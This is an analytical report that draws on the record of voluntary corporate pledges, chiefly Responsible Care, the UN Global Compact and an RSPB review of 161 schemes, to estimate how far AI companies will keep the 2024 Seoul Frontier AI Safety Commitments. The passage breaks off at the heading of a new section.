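# How often companies keep voluntary pledges: the record outside AI as a guide to new commitments

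## What corporate pledges are and why firms sign them

A corporate pledge is a firm's public promise to do something that no law requires. Firms have made such promises about pollution, working conditions, data security and online speech, very often at a government's request. Officials who would rather not legislate, or cannot yet, invite the main companies in an industry to sign a common text. Much of the research on these arrangements comes from environmental policy, where economists and lawyers call them "voluntary approaches".

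Once firms have signed a pledge, someone, perhaps in the ministry that convened it, has to estimate how many will act on it. The wording of the pledge helps only partly, and the firms' own assurances help less. A better starting point is what happened to similar pledges in the past.

This report will use the record of older pledges to estimate how far companies will follow through on a recent one, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 AI companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring severe risks, and to hold back a model altogether if it could not keep those risks below thresholds set in advance.

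In this report, a pledge regime is a set of promises that several firms make under common terms, with no legal duty to join. A government-convened pledge is one that a government or intergovernmental body drafted, hosted or asked firms to sign.

### Three kinds of voluntary approach

In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a 1998 survey for the OECD, Börkey and Lévêque sort voluntary approaches by how involved public authorities are.

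In a unilateral commitment, firms themselves set the targets and the rules for checking them. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984 and that trade associations in more than 30 countries later adopted. Canada's version added outside checks over time, but most unilateral commitments have qualitative targets and no provision for monitoring or sanctions.

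A negotiated agreement is a bargain between an industry and a public authority, which usually promises to hold back a law or a tax unless the industry misses its target. In 1996, for example, German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005, and the federal government announced that it would hold back planned rules on waste heat and energy audits. These agreements may be voluntary only until a firm joins. A Dutch firm could stay out of its industry's agreement with the state, but once it joined, it signed an individual contract that could make it liable in a civil court.

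In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the standard and each firm decides whether to adopt it. The European Union's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, open to firms since 1993, works this way. To register, a firm must adopt an environmental policy, review its sites, set up an improvement programme and submit all of this for examination. In return, it may display a statement of participation.

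A government-convened pledge can combine features of public schemes, negotiated agreements and unilateral commitments. If a ministry drafts the text and firms sign it unaltered, it resembles a public scheme. If the firms bargained over the wording, it is closer to a negotiated agreement. If each firm then sets its own targets, the pledge is still largely a unilateral commitment. For predicting whether firms will follow through, the label matters less than who set the target and who can punish a firm for missing it.

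### Why a firm signs

Keeping a pledge usually costs money, so it helps to ask what the firm gets in return. *Voluntary Approaches*, a late-1990s policy brief from the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, lists three gains: cheaper or easier access to inputs (energy, staff, finance), higher sales to customers who prefer a cleaner firm, and the avoided cost of regulation. The total gain is a useful upper limit on how much effort to expect, but it doesn't show which gains come as soon as the firm signs and which come only if it acts. That difference strongly affects what the firm does after signing.

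One reason firms sign pledges is to forestall a law. Börkey and Lévêque compare Responsible Care in Canada and in France. The Canadian industry faced possible legislation, consumer boycotts and local opposition to its plants, and it ended up with fairly demanding codes. From 1993, two people from elsewhere in the industry and two from outside it assessed each plant. The French association adopted its charter in 1990, with no recent major accident and no law in prospect. It only recommended the codes, and firms reported on themselves. Its 360 signatories accounted for 90% of the industry's turnover, yet Börkey and Lévêque expected little effect on their environmental performance. The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pressure, but it is consistent with this motive. A firm that signs to avoid a law can be expected to do about as much as lawmakers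 require, and to do less once the threat of legislation has passed.

Barth, Brau and colleagues point out in *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* that a firm can gain from a voluntary deal by getting either a softer target than the law would have set or the same target with more freedom over how to reach it. Firms may keep their word in both cases, but the public gets what the law would have delivered only in the second.

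A firm that signs a pledge for the sake of its reputation needs outsiders to notice. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the American branch of Responsible Care, which the chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989 after a decade in which favourable public opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Larger companies were more likely to join, as were those whose names or brands a sample of business students recognised. These firms had the most to lose from a bad reputation. What such a firm does after signing should depend on what outsiders can observe. It has a reason to cut emissions if outsiders can measure them, but if they see only policies and annual statements, it will spend its money on those instead. The American codes allowed this because they required ongoing reduction of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox note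 that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

Some regimes offer practical benefits, which should make firms more likely to keep their pledges. Coglianese and Nash describe Performance Track, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency whose members received low priority for routine inspections. Innes and Sam (2008) mention less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits among the rewards for participants. An agency can withhold such benefits from individual firms, so each firm has a reason to meet whatever conditions the agency checks. Denmark went furthest, giving energy-intensive firms a rebate on the carbon tax. To qualify, a heavy-industry firm had to pay for an independent energy audit and commit to making every carbon-saving investment the audit identified that would pay for itself within four years. If it failed to deliver, it lost the rebate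 and had to repay what it had already saved. Technical advice is a weaker incentive. It should lead to real changes, but mostly to ones that were already profitable and that the firm had lacked the know-how to make.

Some firms also sign because others have. King and Lenox allow that managers may join an association's programme by copying their peers, without any calculation. A firm may also sign deliberately, because its absence from the list of signatories would show that it had refused. Signing removes that problem completely, and carrying out the pledge adds nothing to this benefit, so one would expect such a firm to sign late and then do the minimum. Signing dates therefore give outsiders some evidence of motives they cannot see. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that firms which entered an agreement near its start were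 more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate symbolically.

Most firms presumably have several of these motives, and the motives may differ between departments. The predictions are tendencies, to be weighed against what firms did.

### Free riding and adverse selection

A small invented example shows how a pledge can fail even when keeping it would be good for everyone who signed.

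Suppose ten paint makers of equal size face a proposed law on solvents that would cost each £10 million. The minister signals that she will drop the proposal if at least seven of them voluntarily cut their solvent use, which would cost each firm £3 million. All ten sign a pledge to make the cut.

If all ten then make the cut, each spends £3 million and avoids £10 million. But any one firm could skip the cut and keep its £3 million, because the other nine firms' cuts are enough to stop the bill from being revived. This is free riding, which Delmas and Keller, in *Free Riding in Voluntary Programs*, define as benefiting from another firm's actions without sharing the costs. A firm that never signed could free ride in the same way.

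Once only seven firms are cutting, each has reason to carry on, because backing out would save it £3 million but bring back a £10 million bill. Unfortunately, doing nothing is also stable. If every firm expects the rest to do nothing, none will start, because a firm that cuts alone pays the £3 million and still gets the bill. The same pledge, signed by the same ten firms with the same costs, could therefore lead to seven firms following through or none.

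It is less clear how often firms free ride in practice. Börkey and Lévêque expected free riding wherever an industry answers for its target collectively, but they reported that the little evidence available in 1998 did not support this. German industry had beaten its target for phasing out CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, under a collective agreement. But substitutes happened to cost the same as the old chemicals, so a firm would have saved almost nothing by not switching, and consumers were pressing for the change. The Dutch dealt with the problem more directly by tying each firm's promises to its operating licence. If the authorities repeatedly rejected a firm's environmental plan, that firm faced a stricter licence, whatever its competitors did.

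Besides free riding, a pledge can suffer from adverse selection, in which the worst performers are the most likely to join. Suppose that six of the ten paint makers run clean plants and four run dirty ones, and that they are offered a different pledge, with no entry check and no real duties. Joining costs £1 million in fees and paperwork. Signing gives a firm some protection from campaigners and lawyers, which is worth £2 million to a dirty firm but only £500,000 to a clean one, which has little to fear. The four dirty firms therefore sign and the six clean ones don't. A comparison of members with non-members would then show that the members are dirtier, even before the pledge has had any effect.

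Something like this seems to have happened in the American Responsible Care program. King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were firms in the dirtier branches of the industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members after joining. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The association did not expel any members for failing to meet the codes during the period studied.

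Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme also changed later. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, one of the two researchers describes newer work in which participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. The early result is therefore best read as a finding about a programme with no entry check and no penalties, rather than a permanent fact about the chemical industry.

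### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which a given result occurred. If firms met the target in 40 of 100 earlier agreements, the base rate is 40%, which is a reasonable first guess for the next agreement without other information. It is difficult to decide which past cases are comparable. The cases chosen are called the reference class, and different choices can give very different base rates.

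A broad set of past agreements provides many cases, but many of them may differ from the pledge being assessed. Börkey and Lévêque reproduce a count of 312 negotiated environmental agreements in the European Union, of which 107 were Dutch and 93 German. In a separate sample, 90% of the Dutch agreements were legally binding and 97% of the German ones were not. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the Dutch agreements met their targets and 30% of all the others did. The overall rate would be 47%. Someone who applied that rate to a new non-binding pledge would overestimate its chance of success by 17 percentage points, and the large number of cases would make the estimate look reliable.

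One can narrow the comparison class to match new commitments more closely, first by dropping binding agreements, then those that cover a single country, then those in industries where the technology barely changes. Each cut improves the match but leaves fewer cases. If five remain and firms kept two of them, the base rate is 40%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to be almost any help. If firms kept 120 out of 300, the rate is still 40%, but the interval runs only from about 34% to 46%.

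Counting firms instead of regimes gives a larger sample, since a single regime may have hundreds of members, but it helps less than it appears to. The ten paint makers were watching each other, so they either mostly followed through or all failed together, and their ten results carry little more information than one. King and Lenox make a similar point about their own data, cautioning that their study represents "a single case" despite including thousands of firms.

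Every choice of class involves this trade-off, but one can calculate the rate for several classes and see how much the results differ, or start from a wide class and adjust for the few features that seem to have made a difference in the past. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, separates energy agreements between governments and industry by one such feature, whether they were wholly voluntary, backed by a threat of later taxes or regulation, or accompanied by an energy or carbon tax. With either method, it is safer to choose the classes before looking at the results, because there are enough old pledges, and enough ways to group them, to support almost any figure.

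## Deciding what counts as follow-through: the UN Global Compact

A base rate depends on which outcome you count, as well as which cases. Follow-through is what a signatory does after signing, and you can measure it at four levels: staying in the pledge, reporting on it, meeting its terms and changing practice.

A firm stays in a pledge if it is still listed as a signatory some years later. It reports if it publishes the information about itself that the pledge requires. It meets the text if it does what the pledge specifies, such as adopting a policy or reaching a target. It changes practice if it does something costly that it wasn't doing before, such as cutting its emissions or dropping a supplier that employs children.

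Each level usually costs a firm more than the one below, but firms can skip levels. If a pledge asks only for a written policy, a firm can meet it in full without changing what it does. A small firm may clean up its plant and never do the paperwork. Evidence is also scarcer at the higher levels. Anyone can check a membership list in an afternoon, but finding out whether a thousand companies treat their workers better takes years and usually requires data collected by others.

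The UN Global Compact shows how much the definition of follow-through matters. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced the Compact in 1999, and the UN launched it in July 2000. A company joins by sending a letter in which its chief executive supports ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The UN added the tenth, on corruption, in 2004. The principles draw on widely accepted UN documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they contain no numerical targets. John Ruggie, who did much of the thinking behind the Compact, described it as a learning forum, where companies would present what they had done, other members would discuss it, and good practice would gradually drive out bad. According to its *Integrity Measures Policy*, the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor how its participants perform.

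### A penalty for silence

The Compact does enforce its requirement for an annual report, the Communication on Progress. It eventually delists companies that stop sending the report, removing them from its public list.

The report itself is not very demanding. Under the UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025), a company submits a standard statement of support from a senior executive and either an online questionnaire or a sustainability report in its own format. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, point out that neither the Compact nor an outside auditor verifies the claims in these reports. The Compact relies on campaigners and the public to notice false ones.

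The rule has become stricter over time. Under the version adopted in 2004, a company that missed one deadline became "non-communicating", a second miss in a row made it "inactive", and the Compact removed it after a further year of inactivity. The Compact first removed companies in January 2008, when it removed 394. According to Berliner and Prakash, a company could go four full years after joining without reporting before it was removed, until changes in 2009 cut this to two. The 2009 changes also made the content requirements slightly stricter. Reports previously had to describe action in at least two of the four subject areas, but now had to cover all four by a company's fifth year.

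Today every company must report between 1 April and 31 July. The Compact classes those that miss the window as non-communicating, and delists them on 1 January if they still haven't reported by 31 December. New members must submit their first report in the calendar year after they join. A company that joined during 2025 and never reported would be delisted on 1 January 2027, between one and two years after joining. It could then apply to rejoin by submitting a completed report with its application.

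The change in the rule makes it hard to use membership to compare follow-through across periods. A company that signed in 2002 and did nothing afterwards would have counted as a member for years, while one that did the same after signing in 2025 would drop off the list much sooner. A fall in the retention rate between the two periods could therefore come entirely from the change in the rule.

In practice, the Compact expels companies only for failing to report. It can also delist a company for serious abuses of the principles, but only as a last resort, and only if the company has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. In a 2010 interview that Berliner and Prakash quote, Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, was asked whether it had ever expelled a company over ethics. He replied that the Compact "does not make judgments" and that it had deliberately kept its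 entry barrier low.

### Members, leavers and denominators

The figure usually cited is the number of participants, which the UN Global Compact (2026) puts at more than 25,000. That total includes universities, charities, trade unions and business associations as well as companies. The participants that aren't companies make no promise about their own factories or supply chains, and they have a different reporting rule, which requires a report every two years. A study of corporate pledges should exclude them.

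The UN Global Compact gave a separate figure of over 23,000 companies when it announced its strategy for 2026 to 2030. The two totals are rounded and come from different dates, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of the non-business membership, perhaps 2,000 or 8% of the whole. The share is similar in UN Global Compact Network Italy, a national branch that publishes a breakdown. Its 791 members are 336 large companies, 397 small and medium-sized ones and 58 non-business organisations (7%).

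The non-business share used to be much larger. In mid-2008, according to the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008), 4,619 of the 5,982 participants were businesses, so nearly a quarter were not. In November 2016, the Compact applied its newer reporting rule to non-business participants for the first time. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, noticed that their number had dropped from 5,332 to 2,983 within a month. This caused a sudden fall in total membership that had nothing to do with companies.

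By June 2026 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page listed 20,671 names, but not all of them are companies that failed to report. The list also includes non-business organisations, members that asked to leave, companies that merged with others, and subsidiaries whose parent company now reports for them. An industry association in Switzerland, for example, joined only in April 2025 and later asked to withdraw, according to its *Company Information* page. An older version of the list had 16,095 names under a heading that referred only to failure to report, so non-reporting doesn't account for all of the growth between the two versions.

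Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008* gave a count of 1,005 in October 2009, and Rasche put the number of delisted businesses at 7,500 in late 2016. There seems to be no exact current figure for businesses alone. If the roughly 2,300 non-business organisations on the delisted list in 2016 are still there, at most about 18,300 of its 20,671 names can be companies. With 23,000 companies as current members, that would mean a little over half of all the companies that ever joined are still in. This estimate is crude and counts a merger as a departure, but it is unlikely to be off by a factor of two.

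Yearly figures look much better, but it is easy to use the wrong denominator. Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* gives a total for the whole year, but its 10% expulsion rate covers only the second half, when the Compact expelled 372 companies and 3,760 were due to report. Dividing 657 by 3,760 gives 17%, which is wrong because it compares twelve months of expulsions with six months of deadlines. The article doesn't say how many companies were due to report in the full year. If about as many were due in the first half, the annual rate would be 657 out of 7,520, or just under 9%.

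About nine in ten of the companies with a report due kept their membership that year. But a scheme that lost 10% of its members every year would have only 59% of an original group left after five years. The same companies could therefore be described as having 90% or 59% follow-through, so a base rate is of little use without the period it covers.

The reporting rate is lower than the staying-in rate because, in 2014, companies were expelled only after two consecutive years without a report, so those that had missed only their latest report were still members. The current rules make this gap directly visible. In early September 2026, five weeks after the deadline, the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed 4,715 names, down from 4,941 two weeks before. Nearly all of these should be companies, since the 31 July deadline applies only to businesses. That is about one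 in five of the 23,000 company members. The true share among companies with a report due is probably somewhat higher, since those that joined in 2026 don't have to report until 2027. Some of the listed companies will catch up before the end of December.

The Compact also received nearly 15,000 reports in 2024. Dividing by its 23,000 members gives a reporting rate of 65%, which is almost certainly too low because the membership figure is more recent than the reports and a parent company's report can cover its subsidiaries. Based on the recent data, about 80% of members seem to report on time.

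### What delisting picks up

Researchers have found that delisting is related at least as much to a company's size and location as to its conduct, which suggests that it is not a good proxy for broken promises.

The largest study, *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), covered all 15,853 active and delisted business participants from 2000 to 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. A local network, which is a national branch that runs events and helps members, made firms less likely to leave.

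The same study found that early adopters were less likely to leave than late ones, which would fit what Delmas and Montes-Sancho found about late joiners in a different scheme. But an earlier version with the same number of participants, the conference paper *What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2018), found that early adopters faced a higher risk. This may be because early joiners had more time in which to be delisted. A company that joined in 2001 had fourteen years and one that joined in 2013 had barely two, so early joiners can look worse in a simple count even if their risk in any given year is lower. Either way, the published version is the one to use, but a finding that changed sign between drafts shouldn't carry much weight in an estimate.

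Knudsen (2011), in *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact*, found that small firms were more likely to be delisted, and that a company's home country mattered after controlling for its size and sector. She also found that companies were less likely to be delisted if they came from countries with well-functioning public institutions and, to a lesser extent, from internationally competitive economies or those that invest heavily abroad.

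There are at least two possible explanations for this. Companies in well-governed countries may take their commitments more seriously, perhaps because foreign customers and investors are watching, or they may simply have staff whose job is to write reports. A listed company with a sustainability department can produce a Communication on Progress with little extra effort, while a family firm with 30 employees has to take someone off other work. The results on firm size point towards the second explanation, and so does the effect of local networks, since a local office can remind members of the deadline and help them fill in the form. The ability to produce reports probably isn't the only reason, but it matters enough to make delisting a poor measure of conduct. Delisting will miss large companies that report reliably and change nothing, and it will wrongly count some small ones as failures.

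### Costly and cheap improvements

Berliner and Prakash tried to measure conduct more directly. They followed 2,950 large, publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010. Only 42 had joined the Compact by the end of 2009, and the rest served as the comparison group.

Berliner and Prakash measured conduct with the KLD ratings, in which analysts mark companies on yes-or-no indicators. Some indicators are "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy. Others are "concerns", such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions or a recent major controversy over labour conditions in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to earn and concerns as costly to fix. This is a judgement, but it has some support. A company can earn a strength for a programme that achieves nothing, and the definition of the clean energy strength includes merely acknowledging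 that climate change affects the business. Berliner and Prakash also cite Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), who found that the environmental concerns tracked companies' actual pollution and compliance with regulations, while the strengths did not.

The companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than those that did not, much as dirtier firms had joined Responsible Care. Berliner and Prakash therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change among non-members over the same years.

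Relative to that trend, members gained about 1.1 strengths and about 0.5 concerns. They added more policies and programmes, but their record on the costly items got worse. Concerns rose in all 14 models that Berliner and Prakash report, although in two the rise was significant only at the 10% level. In one of those two, the gain in strengths was not significant. When they matched each member with five non-members of similar size, profits and sector, the rise in concerns was about half as large as in the full sample.

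There are reasons to be cautious about the worsening. A company may join because it can see a scandal coming, in which case its concerns would have risen anyway. Membership may also attract scrutiny. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that analysts seemed to look harder at members' strengths but not at their concerns. However, the test could not control for fixed differences between companies.

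They also tried to isolate the effect of joining by using the number of a company's peers that have joined. Companies tend to copy others in their sector, so this number helps predict whether a company joins, and the researchers argue that it should have no other effect on the company's conduct. This method puts the rise in concerns at 3.5 standard deviations, about five times the main model's estimate, which seems implausibly large. A controversy that hits a whole sector could push several companies to join and also raise concerns about all of them, and the estimate would then count the controversy's effect as an effect of joining.

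Because the sample includes only 42 members, all large American companies, the safer conclusion is that membership brought no visible improvement on the costly measures. It is much less certain that membership caused harm.

The 42 companies also allow a rare comparison between reporting and changed practice within one group. The Compact eventually delisted four of them for failing to report. The other 38, or 90%, stayed in, and presumably reported at least often enough to do so. Yet the 42 companies as a group show no improvement in their practices.

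### Why other studies found improvement

Berliner and Prakash review several studies with more favorable findings about the Compact. None looks like bad evidence for the question it addressed.

Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010) found that, among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely than non-members to have an internal human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz (2013) looked at the 20 largest automotive and utility companies and found that members were more likely to publish sustainability reports under the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used reporting framework. However, Hamann and colleagues (2009) found no effect of membership on how the top 100 companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange checked their operations for human rights problems.

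Berliner and Prakash offer two explanations for the favourable results. The studies that found them didn't measure conduct directly, and they didn't account for companies choosing whether to join. A large company with a big public affairs department is more likely both to sign the Compact and to have a human rights policy, and it may have had the policy first.

Berliner and Prakash ran both easy and demanding measures through the same series of models, so we can check which explanation matters more. On strengths, which resemble what the favourable studies counted, members are 2.4 standard deviations ahead of non-members in a simple comparison that adjusts only for the year and for companies' size and profits. The gap falls to 1.5 when each company serves as its own baseline, and to 0.9 when companies are also matched by sector. Selection therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent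 advantage, but a clear advantage remains. When the same model is applied to concerns instead of strengths, it shows members getting worse rather than better.

Selection inflated the favourable results, but the verdict changes with the level of follow-through measured. Had Bernhagen and Mitchell used the more careful design, they might well have found a smaller effect, but it would still have been an effect on policies. The list of sustainable corporations is harder to place. It could reflect real conduct, but a comparison at one point in time can't show whether the companies on it were already among the best before they joined the Compact. The South African study fits reasonably well, since checking operations for abuses takes more work than writing a policy, although with 100 companies it could easily have missed a modest effect.

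Defenders of the Compact can object that critics judge a learning forum by a standard it never set itself. This has some force as a complaint about the critics' tone but seems weaker as an argument about the evidence. If companies with poor records join and learn from others, their records should improve relative to those of companies that stayed away, and a difference-in-differences design can detect that improvement. The United States had an active local network during these years, so the American members had access to the learning that was supposed to help them. Learning may take longer than a decade, or work better for small firms in poorer countries, and Berliner and Prakash's sample can't be used to test either possibility.

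There is little sign yet that newer data will settle the matter. Members now answer the same set of questions in a questionnaire, which should make answers comparable between companies and over time. But a company may upload its own report instead, and the answers are still self-reported. When the Compact announced its 2026–2030 strategy, it described the nearly 15,000 reports of 2024 as transparency turning into action, but the figure shows only that many companies report. A new anti-corruption training programme aims to enrol 500 companies, which would likewise measure participation but not whether any of them paid fewer bribes.

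### Choosing the level

A workable rule is to count whatever the convenor would have required if it had passed a law instead. If the law would have required only disclosure, the reporting rate of about 80% can be used as the rate of follow-through. A buyer who wants suppliers to be open about their impacts can also reasonably count reports. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) describe companies that look for suppliers who have joined voluntary programmes like the Compact, and study when Compact membership is a useful signal that a supplier will be open in this way. If the law would have required less pollution or safer workplaces, the right measure is change in practice, preferably based on data that the companies did not produce themselves and compared with non-members.

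Such data often won't exist, especially for a pledge only a year or two old. One then has to use the highest level anyone has measured, name that level next to the figure, and treat the figure as a likely ceiling on changed practice. It may not be a ceiling for small firms, since some change what they do without reporting it.

A pledge with several duties may need more than one follow-through rate. If companies in earlier schemes usually published what they had pledged to, that would be fair evidence that companies will publish their safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments. It would be weak evidence that they will hold back a model, because doing so could cost them far more.

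High compliance with no change in conduct is a sign that someone has counted at the wrong level. It can also mean that the pledge asked only for what its signatories were already doing, which their record from before they signed can help show. But if 90% of members are in good standing and their emissions or labour disputes have followed the same path as non-members', the 90% reflects how easy it was to remain in good standing. It would be far too high as a forecast of how many of the next signatories will keep a promise when doing so becomes difficult.

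## Counting how many schemes meet their targets

The Global Compact is a single scheme, and its principles contain no numerical targets. Estimating how often pledges meet their stated goals requires looking at many schemes that set targets and counting how many met them.

The broadest count of this kind is *Using regulation as a last resort?*, which McCarthy and Morling wrote in 2015 for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. They scored 161 voluntary schemes, most of which started in the 1990s or 2000s. Of these, 94 were in the European Union, and half of those were British. About two thirds of the schemes dealt with environmental matters such as waste or energy efficiency, and the rest with subjects such as advertising, labelling, and health and safety. Governments helped to design or run 68% of them, so the sample is reasonably close to the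 government-convened pledges this report is concerned with.

### Three scores for each scheme

McCarthy and Morling gave each scheme up to three scores, each of which could be 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high).

Target achievement is the share of a scheme's targets that it met or, for some schemes, the share of participants that complied with its rules. A scheme scored 0 for a share of 50% or less, 0.5 for 51% to 75%, and 1 for anything higher. A target counted as met if the result came within 10% of it. To score 1, a scheme also had to meet its most important targets rather than only procedural ones.

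Uptake is the share of the problem that the participants are responsible for, such as their share of an industry's emissions. Where nobody had published that figure, McCarthy and Morling used the participants' market share or the share of relevant firms that took part. The cut-offs are the same as for achievement.

Scoring ambition involves more judgement. A scheme scored 0 if its targets went no further than business as usual or fell short of what the government's policy goal required. It scored 1 if they went well beyond business as usual or matched the policy goal, and 0.5 if they fell in between.

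The RSPB uses an invented example to explain why all three matter. In it, a government wants an industry to cut a pollutant by 20%, and a voluntary scheme adopts the same target. The industry's firms are all the same size, and half of them join. Of those that join, 80% make the full cut and the rest do nothing, like the firms outside the scheme. The participants' emissions then fall by 16%, but the industry's fall by only 8%. Even if every participant complied, the industry's emissions would fall by only 10%, half of what the government wanted.

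McCarthy and Morling multiply the three scores as well as averaging them, because a scheme that hardly any firms join will have little effect on the problem, even if its targets are demanding and its few members meet them all. The scores for such a scheme would still average 0.67, but their product would be 0.

However, the three-point scale makes the product harsher than the example justifies. By the RSPB's own cut-offs, the scheme in the example would score 1 for achievement, 1 for ambition and 0 for uptake, because 50% uptake falls in the lowest band. Its product is 0, even though it delivered 8 of the 20 percentage points that the government wanted. A product of 0 can therefore describe a scheme that did nothing or one that delivered 40% of what the government wanted.

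In practice, companies also sometimes comply with pledges at high rates but achieve little. The multinational companies in the International Food and Beverage Alliance pledged to limit how they advertise to children. Monitors hired by the alliance found compliance above 90%, but children saw only slightly less marketing of unhealthy products. The members sell a fairly small share of the world's packaged food. The pledges also typically treated a programme as children's television only if under-12s made up at least 35% to 50% of its audience.

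### What the RSPB found

McCarthy and Morling could not find enough information to score every scheme on every measure. The numbers of schemes below follow from the percentages they report.

| Measure | Schemes scored | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target achievement | about 147 | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Ambition | about 48 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Uptake | about 84 | 57% | 20% | 23% |

36% of schemes met more than half of their targets, and 23% met more than three quarters. 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one measure.

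The share of schemes with at least one low score, 82%, depends heavily on how much was known about each scheme. Only 16% of schemes have all three scores, and 42% have just one, which gives them only one chance to score low. The published percentages imply that 24% of the schemes with one score avoided a low one, compared with about 18% of those with two. Of the 26 or so schemes with all three scores, only one avoided a low score. If every scheme had all three scores, the share with at least one low score would probably have been well above 82%.

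The achievement score is the most useful of the three for estimating follow-through. Anyone assessing a new pledge can judge its ambition from its text and its uptake from its list of signatories, but they need the past record to estimate whether the signatories will do what the text requires.

Schemes with some government involvement scored low on achievement less often than those that industry ran alone (60% against 73%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With roughly 100 schemes in one group and 50 in the other, the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to one of nearly 30 percentage points. Schemes with government involvement did have a significantly higher average across all their scores (0.31 against 0.16), though not within the UK. The distinction hardly matters for a base rate, since the choice is between 40% and 36%.

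The subject of the scheme mattered much more. 53% of environmental schemes scored low on achievement, compared with 88% of the others, a highly significant difference. This makes it harder to apply the record to AI companies, because a pledge about dangerous AI models is not an environmental one. Counting only the non-environmental schemes would lower the base rate from 36% to 12%. But that 12% amounts to about six successful schemes, and the two groups may not have been judged by the same standard. Environmental schemes often aim at a physical quantity, such as tonnes of waste, while many of the others are codes of conduct for which an evaluator counts breaches.

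McCarthy and Morling recorded whether each scheme operated alongside a supporting law or fiscal incentive, or under a threat of regulation. Of the schemes that did, 34% avoided a low score on every available measure, compared with 8% of the rest. This is the result that best supports the RSPB's case for regulation. Schemes under only a threat did about as well as those with laws or incentives, which fits the earlier observation that firms often sign to forestall a law.

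### Weaknesses in the count

The RSPB campaigns for stronger protection of wildlife, and it used its review to argue against the British government's policy at the time, which was to regulate only as a last resort. Its interest in the result matters most for the ambition scores, because the scorer has to decide what the policy goal required, and less for the achievement scores, most of which rest on a percentage. Three outside academics reviewed a draft, and an annexe lists every scheme with its scores, so readers can at least check them.

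The way McCarthy and Morling found their schemes is probably a bigger problem. They searched the web with English phrases such as "voluntary agreement" and "industry self-regulation", and found 47 British schemes but only nine German and five Dutch ones, although Germany and the Netherlands had accounted for most of the agreements in Börkey and Lévêque's count. *Voluntary agreements as a way to stimulate industrial environment*, an evaluation of Dutch covenants, was generally positive about their ambition, compliance and attainment of goals, and found no sign that more ambitious covenants had lower compliance. Including more Dutch agreements would probably have raised the RSPB's success rate. But most Dutch agreements were legally binding, so leaving them out matters less for predicting what happens to non-binding pledges.

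McCarthy and Morling also did not check the quality of their sources, which include press releases and industry progress reports. Firms that grade themselves are likely to be generous, so this is more likely to make the 36% figure too high than too low. The figure also leaves out schemes that nobody wrote about. It is less clear which way this biases the result, since organisers like to publicise success and journalists like to report failure.

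The comparison between schemes with and without legal backing is also flawed, because the group without backing includes schemes for which McCarthy and Morling had no information. They found evidence of backing for 39% of the schemes, or about 63, and put the other 98 in that group. About 21 of the 63 schemes avoided a low score, compared with about eight of the 98.

Suppose half of the 98 had backing that went unrecorded. If all eight successes were among those 49 schemes, the true rates would be 26% with backing and zero without. If all eight were among the other 49, the rates would be 19% and 16%, and the advantage would almost disappear. Well-documented schemes are also more likely to have their backing on record and, judging by the RSPB's figures, tend to score better. McCarthy and Morling treat this result as indicative only, which seems right.

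The achievement score counts any target that was met, whatever the reason. A scheme can meet its target because of a recession or a cheap new technology rather than the firms' efforts, so the 36% does not measure additionality, the part of a change that would not have happened without the pledge.

Some of these errors push in opposite directions, and there is no good way to calculate their net effect. About a third still seems a reasonable starting point for the share of schemes that meet most of their targets, but it is a rough figure, and a true share of a quarter or a half would not be surprising.

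A count of targets met also leaves out the many schemes that never set any. The IPCC describes a 2003 review by Darnall and Carmin of 61 programmes, mostly American. Two thirds did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirements. A scheme without targets can't miss one, but it would be odd to count it as a success or to ignore it when asking how often voluntary schemes work.

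### Closer studies of fewer agreements

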